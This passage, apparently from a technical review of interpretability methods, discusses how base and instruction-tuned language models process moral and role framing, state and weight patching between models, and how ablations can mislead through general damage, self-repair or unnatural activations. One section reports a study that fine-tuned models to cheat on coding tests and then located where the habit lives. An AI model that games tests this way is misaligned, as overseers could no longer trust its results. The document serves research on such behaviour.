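The average framing direction may account for little of the effect. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier account of the project based on 40 dilemmas, reports that steering the model along this direction recovered less than 5% of the judgment gap. This makes it hard to justify treating the direction's alignment as the main sign that the model uses the frame.

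Probe results from the early layers also may not show that the base model represents moral framing. In the first layer, attention can bring the answer position little more than a weighted mixture of the words in the text, so a probe could separate the two versions by vocabulary alone. In one pair about a mass killing, the killer narrates the sympathetic version and a boy who dies in it narrates the condemning version, so the two differ in narrator, facts and word choice as well as in moral slant.

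In one of the study's controls, replacing the names in 40 dilemmas left probe accuracy at 0.992 but reduced the tuned model's shift from 8.96 to 6.19. However, this control left most of the vocabulary unchanged. In ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary, the tuned model shifted by 10.78 logits. This is good evidence that its answer depends on more than emotional words, but it doesn't show what the early probes detect. After controlling for writing style, the probes in *Shingeki no Features* peaked at 80% accuracy.

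Patches at the answer position also cannot show where in the dilemma's text the model forms the frame. Patching the text tokens would be difficult because the versions of the dilemma differ in length and few of their words line up.

Other evidence fits parts of the conclusion. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, which covers 13 models and six moral systems, finds that base models already contain a shared set of directions for moral endorsement, but that supervised fine-tuning reshapes them. Tuning may therefore change the representation as well as its use. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared how attention heads respond to moral wording before and after tuning. The relative importance of the heads changed little, but their total effect fell by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and 46% in Qwen2.5-3B, and rose by 20% in Qwen2.5-14B.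 By this measure, the two small base models responded more strongly to moral wording than their tuned versions did, so the lack of response in Gemma's base model may not be typical.

### Exchanging states and weights between models

If tuning changes only how later layers use the frame, the tuned model's later layers should work on states from the base model. Several studies have exchanged states between models, though none of them for moral framing:

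| Study | What it exchanges | Where this matters | Early layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* | States at the system prompt or the assistant header | Layers 11–19 of 36 | No effect at layers 0–8 |
| *Alignment is Localized* | States at one layer | Middle layers of 16 | Little effect |
| *Represented but misread* | States at chosen groups of positions | Instruction positions at layers 6–10, later positions from layer 12 | Part of the effect |
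| Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation* | All states entering the later layers | Every boundary tested | No boundary before 40% of depth |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching* | Activations or weights of single components | Middle-layer heads for activations | Important for weights |

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models, rather than base models, under fixed system prompts to acquire habits such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. They tested whether each habit spread to other system prompts, then replaced states in the fine-tuned model with those of the original chat model on the same input. In Qwen3-4B, replacing states at one early layer did not reduce cheating. At layer 16, replacing the states of the assistant header, the template tokens that open the reply, reduced the cheating rate from 72% to 46% in a model trained as a "helpful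 assistant".

Replacing the states at the system prompt removed more of the habit when it appeared only with the training prompt, but the assistant header mattered more when the habit also appeared with other prompts. So fine-tuning can attach a behaviour either to a particular frame or to tokens that every conversation contains.

Patching layers 20 to 35 also had no effect, but the method makes this result likely. Zhao and colleagues replaced the states only while the model read the prompt. During generation, the fine-tuned model can still attend to the header's unpatched states in the layers below the patch, and fine-tuned weights process the new tokens at every layer.

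*Alignment is Localized* compares Llama 3.2 1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The paper reports that copying the Instruct version's states into the base model raises the preference for the better reply mainly in the middle layers, and it singles out layer 8. In a regression of these gains on the distance between the two models' states, only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. But that coefficient is −0.18, so a larger distance at layer 8 goes with a smaller gain.

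The weak late effect in this study is also puzzling, because exchanging the whole stream after the last layer should reproduce the tuned model's preferences almost exactly. Either the patch covered less than the whole stream, or the two models differed little on these replies. If they differed little, the middle-layer gain (an average of about 160 in log-probability at layer 9) would be far larger than the difference between the models and would come from combining two mismatched halves of a network. *Represented but misread* describes such an effect. In one comparison, inserting tuned states at layer 12 moved the base model's score to −0.48, although the tuned model scored −0.04.

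That paper also provides an exception to the null result in early layers. At layers 6 to 10, the instruction's states carried part of the difference between the OLMo 2 models, but the states of the text to be summarised never transferred it. By that depth, tuning had therefore changed how the model handled the instruction, while the states of the text remained largely interchangeable between the models.

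Zhou tests more directly whether later layers work on base-model states. Two models continue the same text until they first choose different tokens. The measure Y is then the logit of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's. With U for the states entering the later layers, L for those layers, and B and T for base and tuned:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_T) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_T = Y(U_T, L_T) − Y(U_T, L_B)

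C = Δ_T − Δ_B

If C is zero, the tuned later layers have the same effect whichever model supplies their input. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with the boundary at roughly 60% of depth, they added 0.76 logits after base states and 2.44 after tuned states, so C was 1.68. For general instruction following, tuning therefore changes the representation that the later layers receive as well as how they read it. In a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the later layers had nearly the same effect on mathematical prompts with either input, adding 3.43 logits after base states and 3.28 after the model's own.

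Another experiment by Zhou tests something closer to a frame. Zhou fine-tuned two versions of a model to give the same replies in four output formats. One version received the request in ordinary words and the other received it as an arbitrary code. C was higher with the code than with ordinary words, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that a model can reuse its existing processing for a familiar instruction but has to learn new processing in earlier layers for an unfamiliar one. However, "earlier" here includes middle layers, and in Llama, C was still negative in two of the three runs with codes.

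Sun and colleagues exchange weights as well as activations. They insert one component from a tuned Llama model into its base model and measure how far the base model's state moves towards a direction associated with the instruction. For an instruction to answer in capital letters, exchanging activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while exchanging weights identified MLP neurons in shallow layers. Restoring the neurons recovered much more of the behaviour than restoring the heads.

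The two results are compatible. A head's measured effect under activation patching includes everything that earlier layers have fed into it, whereas a component's measured effect under weight patching includes only what training changed in its own weights. Tracing back from the 20 most important heads led to many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of 0.51 on this task. The overlap is partly a result of the method, because both neuron rankings give more weight to parameters that training changed a lot. Even so, a null result from exchanging activations in early layers doesn't show that training left those layers unchanged.

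### Why an early null does not mean that the frame bypasses early layers

Suppose that in an invented 16-layer model, the first layer turns "good" or "bad" into a vector that represents the role, and does so identically in the base and tuned versions. Training has changed only a head at layer 9, which now reads this vector and uses it to choose the answer. The tuned model's logit difference is +3 for the good student and −3 for the bad one, and the base model's is 0 for both. Three patches at the role word after layer 2 then give:

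| Receiving run | Source of the patch | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned model, "bad" | Tuned model, "good" | −3 | +3 |
| Tuned model, "good" | Base model, "good" | +3 | +3 |
| Base model, "good" | Tuned model, "good" | 0 | 0 |

Neither patch between models has an effect at layer 2, although the whole effect of the role passes through that layer. The second row shows that the base model's early state contains everything the tuned model needs. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found no effect when they replaced the early states, which shows that the habit survives without the fine-tuned versions. But the states they inserted came from a run with the same system prompt, so they still carried the frame.

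Varying the prompt and the model together would show where the base model's processing of the frame stops being good enough for the tuned model. For moral framing, one would copy the base model's states at every position into the tuned model after layer ℓ, once for each version of a dilemma, and measure the remaining shift:

G(ℓ) = Y(U_B(sympathetic), L_T) − Y(U_B(condemning), L_T)

Here Y is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. The average of G should start near the tuned model's 12.18 at the embeddings and end near the base model's 0.04. If it stayed high up to layer 20, the base model would be building a representation that the tuned layers can use, as "decoded but unused" implies. An early fall would suggest that tuning had changed how the first layers process the frame.

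*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a design of this kind to study carrying in arithmetic. It swaps states between models from two stages of training and between problems with opposite carries, then subtracts the effect of swapping models on the same problem. With only 15 pairs of problems and patches at layers 27 and 28, it found no sign that later training had changed how the model encodes the carry. The same subtraction would be useful for studying frames, because joining the halves of two models can shift the answer even when the prompt stays the same.

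## Ablating early layers and telling lost framing from general damage

Deleting part of a model, like joining the halves of two models, can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the frame. Suppose an experimenter removes a model's first layer, and the good and bad students begin to give the same answers. The layer may have carried the role, or the model may have stopped working. These two explanations are harder to tell apart for early layers than for late ones, because nearly everything the model does depends on the output of the first few layers.

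### What each kind of ablation removes

| Ablation | What takes the activation's place | What the model loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything in the activation, including what it shares with all other activations |
| Mean | The average over many prompts | Whatever varies among those prompts |
| Resample | The value from some other prompt | The original information, with another prompt's information in its place |
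| Layer skipping | Nothing, because the stream bypasses the layer | The outputs of both blocks at every position |

A mean ablation is hard to interpret unless we know which prompts went into the mean. Suppose two numbers describe an activation at a role word. The first is 10 for every role word, and the second is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Zeroing turns (10, 1) into (0, 0), which removes both the information that the word is a role word and the kind of role. The average over many role words might be (10, 0), which removes only the kind of role. An average over recipes and news reports might be (3, 0), which also removes most of the information that the word is a role word.

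Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resampling has the advantage of using activations from real runs, but one replacement can differ a lot from the next. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts. On average, these removed the ablated layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effect varied substantially between replacements.

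### Why early ablation harms almost any behaviour

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy and that the middle layers were especially robust. The first layer was the exception in every model. Without it, the models spread their predictions thinly over many tokens instead of settling on one repeated token.

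A flat output is a problem for a framing experiment because when a model's predictions barely depend on the prompt, the gap between the two frames falls to about zero, whatever the first layer normally does with roles. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than skipping one, probably because both layers still contribute to the residual stream.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. They also write that it depends only on the current token, which may be a fair approximation but can't be strictly true of a layer that contains attention. The MLP block seems to matter most. Zhang and Nanda remark that the first MLP block in GPT-2 has a large influence whatever the task, and for this reason they disregard the high scores at the first three layers in their factual-recall sweep. The sweep restored five MLP layers at a time, so if the windows were centred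 on the plotted layer, only the windows for those three layers included the first MLP block.

An early peak in a sweep over MLP blocks may therefore have little to do with frames. If ablating the first MLP's output at "good" removes the framing effect, we learn little more than that the model has to identify which word is in the prompt.

Early layers also assemble words from their pieces, a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to locate this process at layer 1 of Llama2-7B for English. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one, and the MLP block combines it with the last piece's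 embedding.

If a system prompt says "You are a Libertarian" and ablating layer 1 removes the political slant, the model may simply have failed to combine the tokens of "Libertarian" into a word. Single-token role words avoid this problem, but the question will usually contain other words that are split into several tokens, and the same ablation disrupts those.

In many language models, heads throughout the network give a large share of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever that token is, which makes it an attention sink. Early layers typically give this token an unusual state, with a few entries much larger than the rest, and an ablation that flattens this state can change how later heads distribute their attention over the whole prompt. In the attention knockouts described earlier, blocking the first token alone damaged predictions. The first token is usually a marker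 that precedes the frame, so its state is identical under both frames, and an experimenter can leave it out of the ablation without sparing any of the frame's information.

Finally, the error from an ablation carries into every later layer. In a 16-layer model, ablating layer 2 leaves fourteen layers working on a residual stream unlike those they were trained on, compared with only two after ablating layer 14. Attention can also spread an error at one token to the tokens after it.

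Removing late layers can do surprisingly little damage. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half the layers of some open models with little loss on question answering. They chose which layers to remove and then repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning, so their result isn't directly comparable to ablating layers during a run. Still, comparing early and late ablations will tend to make almost any behaviour seem to depend on the early layers.

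### When later components hide the loss

The opposite error is also possible. The model may compensate for an ablation, so that a component which normally carries the frame looks unimportant.

McGrath and colleagues found that when one attention layer is ablated, a later one can compensate. They call this the Hydra effect. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18 at the answer position in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than usual. Later MLP blocks, which normally suppress the favoured answer, also suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, the random deletion of activations, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

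Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They compare the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect D on that logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔD

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and its prediction improved after the ablation.

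Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything else counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this step,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

If a logit is 15, the ablated head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without rescaling it would fall by 0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

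The kind of ablation also affects the rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, resampling reduced the rescaling factor in 90.66% of cases, mean ablation in 98.75% and zeroing in all of them. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it. A logit difference is less affected by this problem. With a difference of 2 instead of a logit of 15, the same calculation gives 0.02 × 2 − 0.51 = −0.47, which is close to the true loss.

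These measurements are of little use for early layers, whose components have almost no direct effect. An early head might contribute only 0.01 to the logit directly, while removing it lowers the logit by 2. The formula then gives −2 + 0.01 = −1.99. Rushing and Nanda describe such negative values as downstream breakage and set them aside, but they are probably normal in early layers.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on early compensation in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output partly opposed the output of the layer before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. When they removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the cosine turned positive, so the next layer was writing some of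 what was missing. This effect was strongest in earlier layers.

A cosine measures only the direction of the replacement, not how much of the lost contribution the next layer restores. GPT-2 showed no such correction, so its ablation results may not carry over to the instruction-tuned models used in most studies of frames. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state it never enters in normal use.

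If ablating one early layer leaves the frame intact, it is worth ablating that layer and the next one together. A joint effect much larger than the two separate effects would be consistent with the next layer compensating for the first. Pairs of layers in the instruction patches also sometimes had a larger effect together than separately. But ablating two layers does more general damage than ablating one, so the joint result needs the same checks as any other.

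### Activations that no prompt would produce

An intervention can also mislead by creating a state that the model would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric case. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r, and we build a new state from the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), is r√2 from the centre and so falls outside the circle, even though both original states were natural. Averaging can cause a similar problem. If natural states lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle.

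Such a departure may be harmless. If a later weight matrix W maps a direction v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so moving the state along v doesn't change W's output. The departure is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural prompts leave inactive, because the model may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

Copying a whole residual-stream state from another run is less likely to produce unnatural activations than mixing parts of two states. Patching adjacent frame tokens at an early layer introduces very little that is unnatural, because only the later tokens keep traces of the original frame, and at that depth the traces are still slight. Such patches disrupt the model much less than early ablations do.

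Patches along a single direction carry more risk. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023, as Grant and colleagues recount, that such a patch can combine a direction the model ignores with one that is normally dormant. An invented state with two coordinates shows how. The first coordinate is +1 for the good student and −1 for the bad one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every natural prompt, but if it ever changed, a later layer would add three times its value to the logit difference. We patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2:

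h_new = h_bad + [v · (h_good − h_bad)] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model uses neither coordinate for the role on natural prompts, yet the logit difference rises by 3 and v looks like the direction that controls the role. Patching the whole state would give (1, 0) and change nothing, so comparing the two patches reveals the illusion in this example.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect it. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Liu and Chen could switch them off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

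Measuring how far the altered state lies from ordinary ones is a natural safeguard, but it did worse than chance on a task about choosing "he" or "she". Nearest-neighbour and local distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at detecting interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway instead of the right mechanism, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those interventions tended to lie closer to ordinary states than the others did.

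Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They held MLP neurons there within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

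Their results for unmodified models are mostly reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one experiment on subject–verb agreement, but the search procedure in that experiment deliberately excluded the genuine direction and looked for another that worked. A researcher who copies states between two prompts runs less risk of such successes than one who trains a direction to produce the desired answer. The test covers neurons only at the answer position, so after an early patch at a role word, it could miss unusual activity at any of the tokens in between.

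*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a simpler check on Gemma 3. Its interventions kept each state's cosine with the original above 0.99 and its length within 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, which the paper considers well within natural variation. However, the middle 90% of natural pairs had cosines of 0.997 or more. At a cosine of 0.997, the part of a state perpendicular to the original is about 8% of the state's length, compared with 14% at 0.99. An intervention could therefore stay above 0.99 and still change a state by nearly twice as much as most natural states differ from each other. The paper's stronger argument is that the interventions moved states about equally far at several token positions but affected the model's behaviour at only one of them, which general disruption wouldn't explain.

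### Why a vector of fixed length is relatively larger early on

Some experimenters add a vector to the residual stream instead of replacing activations, and keep the vector's length the same whichever layer they intervene on. This makes the early interventions stronger, because the stream generally grows as layers add to it. Each block normalises the stream before using it, so the vector's effect depends on its length relative to the stream's.

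If each of ℓ layers added a vector of length 1, with all the vectors at right angles to each other, the total would have length √ℓ, or 4 after 16 layers. Partial cancellation between neighbouring layers slows this growth but does not stop it. With the cosine of −0.2 that Patrawala and colleagues found, the squared length is ℓ − 0.4(ℓ − 1), so the length after 16 layers is about 3.2. The growth can also be faster, since Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs become longer towards the end of all 16 models they measured.

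The stream lengths below are invented. The added vector has length 8 and is at right angles to the stream:

| After layer | Stream length | Relative size of the added vector | Change in direction | Original part left after normalising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 39° | 78% |
| 8 | 40 | 0.20 | 11° | 98% |
| 14 | 100 | 0.08 | 5° | 99.7% |

For a relative size r, the last column is 1/√(1 + r²). At layer 2 the addition rotates the state by 39° and shrinks everything already in it by more than a fifth. At layer 14 it hardly disturbs the state. If the vector changes the model's behaviour only at layer 2, the reason may be its large relative size there. Adding 20% of the stream's length at each of these layers would require vectors of length 2, 8 and 20.

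Additions of the same relative size can have different effects, because the next layer may partly cancel or amplify them. Patrawala and colleagues examined the directions in which a layer had written most and found that the next layer's responses to small additions fell into two clusters. In one, the next layer removed almost all of the addition, and in the other it increased the addition by about half.

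### Checks for general damage

The order below puts the cheap checks first, particularly those that can rule out a framing interpretation straight away.

1. Measure accuracy without the frame. Put neutral filler in the frame's place, apply the same ablation, and ask ordinary questions in the same answer format. If accuracy falls to chance, a lost framing effect means nothing. The questions should be easy. Llama 3.2 1B answers only about half of the exam questions in the student experiment correctly, which leaves little room above the 25% expected from guessing. Huan and colleagues' study of lying included a check of this kind, since their ablation did much less harm when the model was answering honestly.

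2. Try an unrelated frame. If removing a layer makes the model ignore its role and also an instruction to reply in French, the layer may support instructions in general, or the ablation may have caused damage that the accuracy test missed. Either way, the result isn't specific to roles.

3. Make random changes of equal size. The experimenter measures how far the ablation moves each activation, then moves it the same distance in several random directions. If these changes remove the framing effect too, its loss isn't specific to the ablated information. Since the next layer may cancel a random vector more fully than a meaningful one, a stricter control uses differences between states from two unrelated prompts.

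4. Repeat the intervention at later layers, with added vectors scaled to the stream. A weaker framing effect after an early ablation than after a late one doesn't locate the frame, because early ablations weaken most things. It is more informative to plot the loss of framing and the loss of unframed accuracy together and look for layers where only the first is large.

5. Patch in both directions. Damage can easily make two frames indistinguishable, but it has no reason to make a lenient examiner strict and a strict one lenient. If exchanging the same activations moves the two runs towards opposite answers, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

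6. Test held-out wordings. The experimenter chooses the layer and component with one set of prompts, then runs the ablation once on different words for the same frames. Any averages used in the ablation should come from the first set only.

### Two ablations of an invented model

In this example, a 16-layer model judges whether an essay deserves to pass. The system prompt describes the model as a lenient or a strict examiner, and the score is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. The framing gap is the score under the lenient prompt minus the score under the strict prompt. One ablation sets the first MLP's output to zero at every token. The other replaces the third MLP's output at every token with its average over many prompts.

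| Measure | No ablation | First MLP zeroed | Third MLP averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score, lenient | +3.0 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| Score, strict | −3.0 | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Framing gap | 6.0 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Accuracy on easy yes-or-no questions | 94% | 51% | 93% |
| Replies in the requested language | 98% | 2% | 97% |
| Gap after random changes of equal size | – | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Gap after the same ablation at layer 10 | – | 5.6 | 5.9 |

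Zeroing the first MLP output removes the framing gap almost completely, but it also reduces the model to guessing and stops it from following a request for another language. Random changes of the same size have nearly the same effect. The result therefore gives no evidence about where the model handles leniency. Someone who saw only the framing gaps could easily miss this, because ablation at the first layer removes the gap and ablation at layer 10 does not, which is also what would happen if the first layer set the frame.

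Averaging the third MLP output leaves accuracy and the unrelated instruction almost untouched, yet the lenient examiner becomes the stricter one. General damage would bring the gap towards zero, not take it to −3. A reversal may seem odd, since the ablation only removes information, but it can happen if two routes carry the frame and push in opposite directions:

| | Through the third MLP | Through everything else | Total |
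| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | +4.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Strict | −4.5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |

Averaging sets the contribution through the third MLP to zero and leaves −1.5 and +1.5. The block would then contribute 9 logits to a 6-logit gap, and the rest of the model would reduce the gap by 3.

Patching can test this account. If it is right, copying the block's output from the lenient run into the strict one should give 4.5 + 1.5 = +6, a recovery score of 1.5, and the reverse patch should give −6, a score of −0.5. If both patches had little effect, the averaged output would be the likelier cause of the reversal, perhaps because no real prompt produces such a vector. If both patches gave the predicted values, the remaining test would be to repeat the averaging with "generous" and "harsh". A gap near −3 would support the account, while a gap near +6 would suggest that the block responds to the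 particular words "lenient" and "strict".
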